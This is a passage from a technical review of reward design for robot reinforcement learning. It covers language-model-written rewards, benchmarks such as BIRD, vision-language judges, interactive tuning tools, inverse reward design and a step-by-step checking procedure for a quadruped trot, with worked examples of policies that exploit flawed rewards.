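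The fixed terms make the system more stable but limit what a user can ask for. Yu and colleagues note that the system didn't support rewards that vary over time, and that a behaviour such as "walk gracefully" is hard to describe in words. A trot requires some description of its rhythm, which an engineer would have to build in before any user could ask for one.

### Which parts of the loop help

Researchers have since proposed many refinements, usually testing each on their own tasks with their own training code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that implements 14 published methods in one framework. Its developers compared six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

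REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and combines their members, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD, which trained only four policies per search, did worse than the others, but by less than a tenfold difference in training would suggest.

The BIRD developers then took 30 individual design choices, from these methods and from their own ideas, and switched them on one at a time. Four clearly helped:

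| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint by own reward | The search evaluates the policy from the moment in training when it earned most under its own reward, instead of the final policy |
| Summarised feedback | The language model reads a summary of the results |
| Task success as the score | The search ranks candidates by whether the policy completes the task |
| Four turns of history | The language model can refer back to its last few attempts |

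The other 26, including many that the developers had expected to work, had small or uncertain effects. The test covered only nine tasks, so some of them may still be useful. Simple choices also combined well. The developers started from one of the published methods, tried 24 variants on four tasks, and arrived at two new methods that differ only in how they rank candidates. Across all 21 tasks, the version that ranks them by the benchmark's own reward came first, and the version that relies on a model's judgement of images came second, ahead of every published method.

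Revising the generated rewards often adds little. Most are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In a separate test of Eureka, the BIRD developers split 16 candidates into different numbers of rounds, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which were harder. On the easier tasks, most of the benefit comes from writing many rewards and picking a good one, and the outcome depends on how the search evaluates them.

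### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD developers rated 257 video clips of trained policies to find out whether a high benchmark score meant good behaviour. They rated every clip for how well the policy completed the task, and most clips for how naturally it did so. The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta-World has simple tasks for a robot arm, Gym MuJoCo has standard control problems, and Assistax has tasks that involve caring for a person. The HumanoidBench tasks used here are walking and crawling.

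| Benchmark | Average score | Average human mark | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters judged the behaviour more favourably than the benchmark scores did. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher than the scores, because the benchmark rewards an upright body that moves forward and the raters didn't regard the result as walking.

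The high-scoring humanoids described at the start looked unnatural to the raters and scored about the same as scripted hopping and rocking. Since nobody trained the scripted policies, the fault must lie in the benchmark's reward, not in the training. A more alarming case came from Assistax, where a policy for scratching a patient's itch earned a high reward while at one point pressing on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate measure of what patients would prefer.

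Both raters knew the purpose of the study, but the clips didn't show which method had produced them. The raters agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). The HumanoidBench correlation is based on only two tasks, and nearly all the marks were low, which makes it hard for any score to correlate with them. But the verdict on the humanoids is more reliable than these limits suggest, because 70 of their 73 naturalness marks were the lowest possible.

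### Models that watch the robot

If numbers don't capture what a person would notice on video, the search can include a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Most directly, the model can provide the reward, for example by scoring how well each image matches the sentence describing the behaviour. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores are too coarse, because different failures can get the same score. Large models are also slow to run inside a fast simulator. Training one trot candidate took about 98 million steps, so scoring every step would take about 27 hours even at 1,000 images a second.

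The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to judge trained policies. It first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, it looks at frames from each policy's runs, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what went wrong. The search keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 rewrites the subtasks and the reward code to address the faults.

In one example, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. It learned to lean on the package with its chest. The judge gave half marks for hand contact and noted that the robot was pushing with its torso and forearms. The revised code multiplied the reward for pushing by a measure of hand contact:

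$$r_{\text{push}} = \min(c_L, c_R)\,\big(1 - e^{-\max(v,0)}\big)$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the package towards the target, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ are contact scores for the left and right hands. At 0.4 metres per second the speed term is 0.33. A robot with contact scores of 0.4 and 0.1 now earns 0.03 for pushing, while one with 0.9 for both hands earns 0.30.

On four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent reached an average alignment with the instructions of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, which often completed tasks in ways the instructions excluded, such as throwing the package. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. On 12 easier tasks with a robot arm, the two were close on both measures. Most of the gain came from visual analysis of the robot's behaviour, which raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 in a test on one task of each kind. However, the alignment was scored by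 GPT-4.1 rather than by people, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as the model used as the judge. The search also takes a lot of computation, at 240 to 360 GPU-hours for each humanoid task.

ROOT, the system Sadikoglu and colleagues used to train the trot, adds a memory, a tree that stores every reward with its policy, its measurements and a video model's comments. A language model is prompted first to propose which earlier reward to revise and how, then to criticise the proposal, and finally to settle on a plan. If a change makes the gait worse, the search can return to an older branch. The table compares ROOT with the best of five other methods for each gait. Accuracy is the share of the task metric that the policy achieved, and the rating, from 1 to 5, is the average from three vision-language models that took no part in the search.

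| Gait | ROOT: accuracy | Best other accuracy | ROOT: rating | Best other rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 86.8% | 79.6% (Eureka) | 4.67 | 4.67 (Eureka and CARD) |
| Pace | 78.4% | 77.5% (Text2Reward) | 4.50 | 4.56 (Eureka) |
| Canter | 70.5% | 70.8% (LAPP) | 3.61 | 3.50 (CARD) |

ROOT has a clear lead in accuracy only for the trot, but it does well on all three gaits, whereas Eureka, for example, scored 0.8% on the canter. On a real Go2 robot, ROOT's trot kept its diagonal rhythm and was more regular than the trot produced by the manufacturer's controller.

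People judged three of the behaviours: the canter and two crawling gaits for a simulated four-legged "ant". Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons. This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference and the comparisons pooled strong and weak alternatives.

The history appears to improve accuracy a great deal. Over the same three behaviours, average accuracy was 51% for the full system, 11% without the history, and 2% when the video comments were also removed. However, the reported spread reflects three runs of each chosen policy rather than repeated searches, so luck in a single search could explain part of the difference.

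The instructions also supplied some of the details of the gait. The sentence for the trot stated which legs move together, and ROOT's prompt for this gait required a term for the timing of foot contacts. A designer who knows only that the robot should "trot" leaves both details to the language model.

### Separate rewards for what to do and how

An instruction can also fail because it refers to information the reward code doesn't have. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies longer tasks, such as carrying apples and eggs to a sink. The user wants the agent to alternate between apples and eggs on each trip, and to keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. If the state doesn't record the last delivery, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express the first request.

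Their agent has two levels. A high-level policy picks the next subtask, such as "fetch an egg", and a low-level policy carries it out. The language model writes a reward for each:

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_L(s, o, a)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $o$ the current subtask and $o^-$ the previous one. The first can pay a bonus when $o$ and $o^-$ involve different foods. The second can penalise being near the stool only when $o$ involves an egg.

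Qian and colleagues prove that such a pair can express requests that a single reward over states and actions can't. The extra expressiveness comes from memory, as with the bit that let a reward rule out limping. A designer could instead add the subtasks to the state, but two levels make the code easier to write. In a cooking game, the state already contained enough information to reward chopping vegetables in a given order, but only one of the ten usable single rewards did so correctly, compared with 13 of 14 two-level ones. The code for a single reward had to compute from coordinates which vegetable the agent was cutting, whereas the code for a two-level reward could refer to "chop onion" directly.

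Thirty people rated videos from two of the three test environments, again from 1 to 5. For the chopping order, the two-level agents scored 4.47 and the others 1.70. For a rescue task in which the agent should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, the scores were 4.76 and 2.42. Both kinds of agent got similar ratings for avoiding hazards while carrying supplies, which a single reward can express easily. These comparisons include only policies that completed the task. The researchers supplied the list of subtasks. For a trot, a designer could define one subtask for swinging each diagonal pair of legs, and the high-level reward could require the two subtasks to alternate.

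### What the judge cannot see

Language models have largely removed the work of writing reward code, and they rarely make gross errors in it. The BIRD developers checked roughly 600 generated rewards, and every one gave more reward to a competent policy than to a random one. The remaining problem is deciding which of the resulting policies does what the designer wanted, and a faster search makes this harder. As with selecting from a large set of discovered skills, the more candidates the search tries, the more likely it is that the judge mistakes a bad one for a good one, and the language model may then refine that one.

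A vision-language model can judge success well enough when it is visible, as when an arm presses a button. The second-place method in BIRD ranked its candidates using only such a model's judgments. But several results suggest that these models miss things that matter for movement.

The clearest example comes from the trot. The three models that rated the gaits gave 4.61 out of 5 to a policy with 9.8% accuracy, trained with an adapted version of Language to Rewards. That was almost as high as ROOT's 4.67. They gave 3.94 to a policy with 0.0% accuracy from LAPP, a method that learns from a language model's preferences. (The researchers had removed the hand-written reward that LAPP normally includes.) Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from video alone can't establish that the legs are coordinated correctly. The models had videos from three angles, so a better camera position would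 probably not solve this problem.

Judging behaviour from still images is harder. In BIRD, the model gets twenty frames spread evenly over a run. A run of 1,000 steps on the Go2 lasts twenty seconds, so the frames would be about one second apart. If the robot changes feet every quarter of a second, its gait repeats every half second, and the frames may all show the same pair of feet in the air, which would make a perfect trot look like gliding in a fixed pose.

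The judge in BIRD was also least accurate on the best policies. For policies with high benchmark scores, its marks were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Accuracy matters most for these policies, because after a few rounds a search is choosing between good candidates. The comparison assumes that the benchmark score is right, which is doubtful for the humanoids. The human raters did not reliably know when they were wrong either. Marks they gave with low confidence were about as accurate as those they gave with medium confidence, so checking only the least confident marks would miss many errors.

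Some of the faults were in the judge's inputs. The BIRD developers discovered only when people looked at the videos that their model had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. They also found mistakes in the task descriptions. A model that scores every clip it gets may give no sign that a clip is useless.

Supplying measurements as well as images helps with quantities that cameras don't show, such as force. The Reward Design Agent does this by giving its judge the value of each reward term, but those terms are themselves proxies. In the package example, the "hand contact" term measures how close each hand is to the centre of the package's rear face, not whether it touches the package. Two hands hovering 2 centimetres behind the centre would each score about 0.89, so a robot could push with its chest and still collect most of the reward. Hands planted firmly 20 centimetres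 to either side would score only 0.36. A blurry image would give the judge little evidence that a high contact value was wrong.

The measurements should therefore come from the simulator, not from the reward under test. For the trot, a timeline of which feet touch the ground would expose the policies that the three models scored too highly. But choosing that timeline requires knowing that foot contacts define a trot, the same knowledge needed to write a reward by hand.

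## Revising and checking the specification with interactive tools

Designers often don't realise that foot contacts matter until they watch a robot drag its hind legs. They then revise the specification, train again and watch again. Repeating this process faster lets them find more mistakes in a day, but more rounds also make it more likely that a bad policy will look good in one of them.

### Braxlines and its successors

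Gu and colleagues built Braxlines to shorten this loop to minutes. The toolkit runs on Brax, a physics simulator that uses machine-learning chips to simulate many copies of a scene at once. Braxlines offers the two approaches that need no hand-written reward, distribution matching and skill discovery. Both use the same learning algorithm, so a designer can switch between them without changing the rest of the code.

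The toolkit also includes Composer, which assembles environments from reusable bodies, objects, observations and reward functions. A task in which the ant must push an object takes fewer than 50 lines of code. Composer can also vary the shape of a body or put several agents in one scene. A designer could use it to generate quadrupeds with different leg lengths and check whether the same specification makes them all trot.

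Gu and colleagues used Braxlines to run skill discovery on a simulated ant in 3.5 minutes, on a cloud processor that Google offered for free. They report that this was about 100 times faster than an earlier open-source version, though that version used a different simulator. Measuring mutual information or energy distance throughout training can lengthen a run to 10 to 20 minutes, so they recommend it mainly for early debugging and full benchmarks. Without these measurements, a designer has to judge progress by watching the ant's behaviour.

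The main limitation is that the user must choose a few features in which ordinary distance is meaningful. For the trot, suppose the features are speed in metres per second and four foot contacts, each 0 or 1. In the energy distance, one wrong foot contact then counts as much as a speed error of 1 metre per second, which is twice the target speed. Rescaling the features changes this balance, so the designer is again choosing weights. Braxlines also relies on exact simulator states and is not designed to limit the amount of experience it needs, so its fast training would not carry over to a real robot.

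Braxlines is now out of date. According to Brax's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, only the training algorithms are still actively maintained. Version 0.9.0 moved the older interface into a separate module, according to Safety's changelog *Brax*, and SourceForge's *Brax v0.12.4 Release Notes* (2025) list the removal of that module. Braxlines dates from when Brax used the older interface, so running it probably requires an old release.

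PyPI directs users to MuJoCo Playground for ready-made environments and to MJX or MuJoCo Warp for physics. The latter two are versions of the MuJoCo simulator for parallel hardware. According to the *playground technical report* (2025), walking and object-handling tasks that once took days on several machines now take minutes or hours on one graphics processor. The training algorithms named on PyPI all maximise a given reward, so a designer would have to add distribution matching or skill discovery.

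### Changing the weights while the robot moves

Even a few minutes is a long wait for a designer who only wants to know what a higher penalty on effort would do. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) avoided training altogether in *Predictive Sampling*. Their program, MuJoCo MPC, plans a short way ahead and replans continually as the simulated robot moves. The designer supplies a weighted sum of costs, the same form as the reward terms that Yu and colleagues had a language model fill in. For a quadruped, the costs are error in body height (weight 1), distance from a goal position (5), error in orientation (1) and effort (0.25).

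The simplest planner in the program, predictive sampling, repeats five steps:

1. Read the robot's current state from the simulator.
2. Take the current plan. For the quadruped, this is a curve of motor commands defined by three points in time.
3. Make nine copies of the plan and add random noise to their points.
4. Simulate all ten plans 35 steps into the future and add up the costs of each.
5. Adopt the cheapest plan and start again.

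Meanwhile, a separate process sends the robot commands from the current plan. Each update takes 1 to 20 milliseconds. The designer can change the weights with sliders, and the next update uses the new values. Suppose one plan heads straight for the goal, with a total position error of 1.0 and a total effort of 10, while a gentler plan has totals of 1.4 and 4.

| Plan | Cost with effort weight 0.25 | Cost with effort weight 0.5 |
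|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.0 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 |
| Gentle | 7.0 + 1.0 = 8.0 | 7.0 + 2.0 = 9.0 |

When the designer doubles the effort weight, the gentle plan becomes the cheaper one and the robot slows down almost at once.

Howell and colleagues intended predictive sampling as a simple baseline, but it was competitive with more elaborate planners. They think this is partly because the robot's state keeps changing, so a rough plan for the current state is more useful than a perfect plan for an earlier one.

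Another slider sets the planner's attitude to risk, $R$, by transforming the total cost $l$ at each step:

$$\rho(l) = \frac{e^{Rl}-1}{R}$$

At $R = 0$ the cost is unchanged. At $R = -1$ it becomes $1 - e^{-l}$, which never exceeds 1, however large the error. A certain cost of 2 becomes 0.86, while an even chance of 0 or 4 averages 0.49, so the gamble is preferred. Howell and colleagues point out that the bounded rewards common in reinforcement learning have this shape. The speed term in the hand-written trot reward is one example. A designer who tunes plain costs in the planner and then rewrites them as bounded rewards may therefore get a robot that takes more risks.

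The planner looks only a short time ahead, so Howell and colleagues had to give the quadruped a series of target poses to get it across uneven terrain. The method also needs a simulator that runs much faster than real time, which is hard to achieve for cloth or fluids. For periodic movements such as a trot, the researchers expect learned policies to produce more regular motion than planning alone.

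They suggest using the program to design a task and then rebuilding the task in another framework. This is a quick way to find out which terms matter, but the weights may not transfer. Booth and colleagues found that changing the learning algorithm can change how rewards rank, and replacing a planner with a learner is a bigger change. *Do My Samples Help?* (2026), on robots that handle objects, cites two newer packages for this kind of planning: Hydrax, which runs on graphics processors, and Judo, which emphasises ease of use.

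### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

Sliders still require the designer to think in weights. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an earlier prototype for game designers who don't write code. An agent had to get round two walls to reach a goal, and it scraped along them because that was the shortest path. The researchers acted as the designer and compared pairs of clips to teach a reward model the style they wanted, and 50 comparisons were enough.

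They then had to combine style with the original task. With a badly chosen ratio, the agent went to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. The researchers therefore let the designer set a minimum acceptable task reward, $J_{\min}$, and adjusted the weight on style automatically during training:

$$w_{\text{style}} = w_{\max}\,\frac{J - J_{\min}}{J_{\text{start}} - J_{\min}}$$

Here $J$ is the current task reward and $J_{\text{start}}$ is its value before the style training. If the agent starts with a task reward of 150 and the minimum is 120, style has half its maximum weight when the task reward is 135 and none at 120. With a minimum of 150, the agent had no room to change its path. As the researchers lowered the minimum, the agent kept further from the walls.

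A minimum task reward can have a plain meaning, such as "reach the goal within 15 seconds", which a ratio of weights lacks. It resembles the limits in constrained reinforcement learning. It protects only the task reward, so the agent can still exploit any loophole in the learned style reward within those 15 seconds. Microsoft Research had not yet tested the prototype with real designers.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

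All of these tools speed up revision, but the robot still maximises whatever reward the designer wrote last. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the environments the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. The robot later encounters lava and drives straight through it.

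Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she would endorse on reflection, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the feature totals for a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of squares of each terrain. The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

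The average is over the trajectories of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ expresses how competent Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about what she meant:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average feature totals, and $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Without $\tilde Z$, the formula would favour weights that score all behaviour highly.

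There is no lava in $\tilde M$, so the total for lava is zero and any weight on it disappears from the formula. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as before. The formula makes it unlikely that Alice likes grass, because if she did, a reward that steers the robot off the grass would have been a poor choice.

The robot draws several sets of weights from this belief and picks the route whose worst score across these sets is highest. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the short route has six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour has ten.

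| Route | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −6 | −26 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The robot takes the detour, although nobody told it that lava is dangerous.

This reliably kept the robot out of lava in small gridworlds where each terrain had its own feature. It also helped when the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square and had no feature for lava. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

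The robot is cautious about anything new, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The 2017 method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards is feasible, but those possibilities must still include a reward close to the true one. For example, a robot that considers only rewards for forward speed can't become uncertain about whether the true reward also depends on what its feet do.

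### Searching for environments where the reward misleads

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same formula to decide what to show the designer next. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few environments. A program infers a belief about the true reward weights, then picks a new environment where the designer's next revision should most reduce the uncertainty about them. The designer revises the reward to suit that environment, and the cycle repeats.

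For example, suppose two sets of weights are equally likely. If both lead to the same route in an environment, the designer's revision there gives no information about which set is correct. If they lead to different routes, the revision can show which set is correct, an information gain of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six weighted features. They compared the environments their search found with random ones and with the most crowded ones. In tests with simulated designers, their search led to better driving in environments kept aside for evaluation. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the reward caused a crash.

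Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. He and Dragan scored the resulting policies with seven tests that were not part of the reward, including ones for collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The search again gave the fewest violations on average. But in several environments that the experts rated as clear failures, the car violated none of the seven tests, so a search for violations alone would have missed these failures. In some of them, the car only narrowly avoided a collision.

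The study was small and the car was very simple. The method also has to find the best behaviour for every sampled set of weights in every candidate environment, which is feasible with a fast planner but not if each search requires a long training run. With 100 sets of weights and 100 environments, it must do this 10,000 times. At fifteen minutes of training each, that would take about 104 days on one machine.

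### For and against fast loops

The delay before a designer sees a result now ranges from milliseconds to days:

| Loop | Time or computation |
|---|---|
| New plan after moving a slider in MuJoCo MPC | 1 to 20 milliseconds |
| Skill discovery on the ant in Braxlines | 3.5 minutes |
| Fast humanoid training from 2025 | 15 minutes |
| Full search by the Reward Design Agent on a humanoid task | 240 to 360 GPU-hours |

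Users can catch gross errors early if they see the resulting behaviour soon after changing the specification. Brodeur's cars trained for a few hours before anyone saw them driving away from the path. Howell and colleagues argue that a researcher who changes a parameter should not have to wait even minutes to see the effect. Their program lets the user push the robot, which can reveal an unstable posture within seconds.

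However, a designer can also keep revising until a policy happens to pass the one test they look at. Suppose a reward omits foot contacts, so that no choice of weights will reliably produce a trot, but 5% of training runs produce a gait that looks like a trot in a short clip. After four attempts, the chance of having seen at least one such clip is 19%. After 49 attempts, which take about twelve hours at fifteen minutes each, it is 92%. The designer may then conclude that the last set of weights solved the problem. Rewards become overfitted to one algorithm in this way, as many did in the gridworld study by Booth and colleagues.

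The final run can also differ from the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, performance on the true reward rose and then fell as training continued, so short trials could have ended before the decline.

It is better to iterate quickly on some tests and keep others aside until the end than to slow the loop down. A slow loop with a single test has the same weakness as a fast one and finds fewer errors.

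### A checking procedure for the trot

The first two checks need no training, and the last takes the most human time.

1. Write the task metric and a pass mark before training, and keep the metric out of the reward. For the trot, the metric could be the product of four scores that Sadikoglu and colleagues used. If an automatic search chooses among rewards by this metric, the metric is no longer an independent check. The designer then needs a second one, such as the share of half-second windows in which both diagonal pairs of feet leave the ground in turn.

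2. Script the likely exploits and score them. In the hand-written reward from earlier, with a weight of 1 on speed and 0.5 on contacts, a perfect trot earns 1.5 per step before penalties. A robot that drags its hind legs at the right speed always has one foot out of place, so it earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375. If lifting the hind legs adds more than 0.125 to the penalties, dragging scores higher than trotting. Paying for contacts only when all four feet are right widens the gap to 0.5, although a beginner will seldom earn that reward. The exploits should also fail the task metric, unlike the scripted hopping and rocking that scored well in BIRD.

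3. Train a policy and record what a video hides. For each leg, this includes the height of every step, the sliding speed of the foot, the force on the ground and the motor torques. The designer should plot the foot contacts at all fifty steps per second and look at the worst leg and the worst run, because an average over four legs can conceal two that never lift. If something looks wrong, Knox and colleagues suggest editing the recorded trajectory as little as possible to remove the fault and comparing the two returns. If the faulty version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

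4. Test the policy in new environments, such as slopes, slippery floors, heavier loads and commanded speeds other than 0.5 metres per second. A full search like He and Dragan's is too expensive here, but a designer can train a few policies with different weights that all trot on flat ground, then look for terrain on which they behave differently. The number of runs matters too. A robot that falls in one run out of ten still has a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a fall, so ten clean runs say little.

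5. Train on the same reward with a second algorithm, and once more for longer or with a larger network. If the new policy drags its legs, a higher return than the trotting policy's means that the reward is faulty, while a lower one points to the second algorithm's learning.

6. Ask people who did not tune the reward to rate unlabelled clips, mixed with clips of other policies and of a good reference trot. They should answer two separate questions: whether the robot kept the commanded speed without falling, and whether it moved as a trotting animal would. Both are necessary, as the high-scoring but unnatural humanoids in BIRD show. Clips from the side and from behind make it harder for one camera angle to hide a fault.

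If a policy fails any check, the designer revises the specification and starts again from the second step, or from the first if the metric was wrong. An environment that prompted a revision now belongs to the development set, so the next final test needs environments the designer hasn't yet seen.
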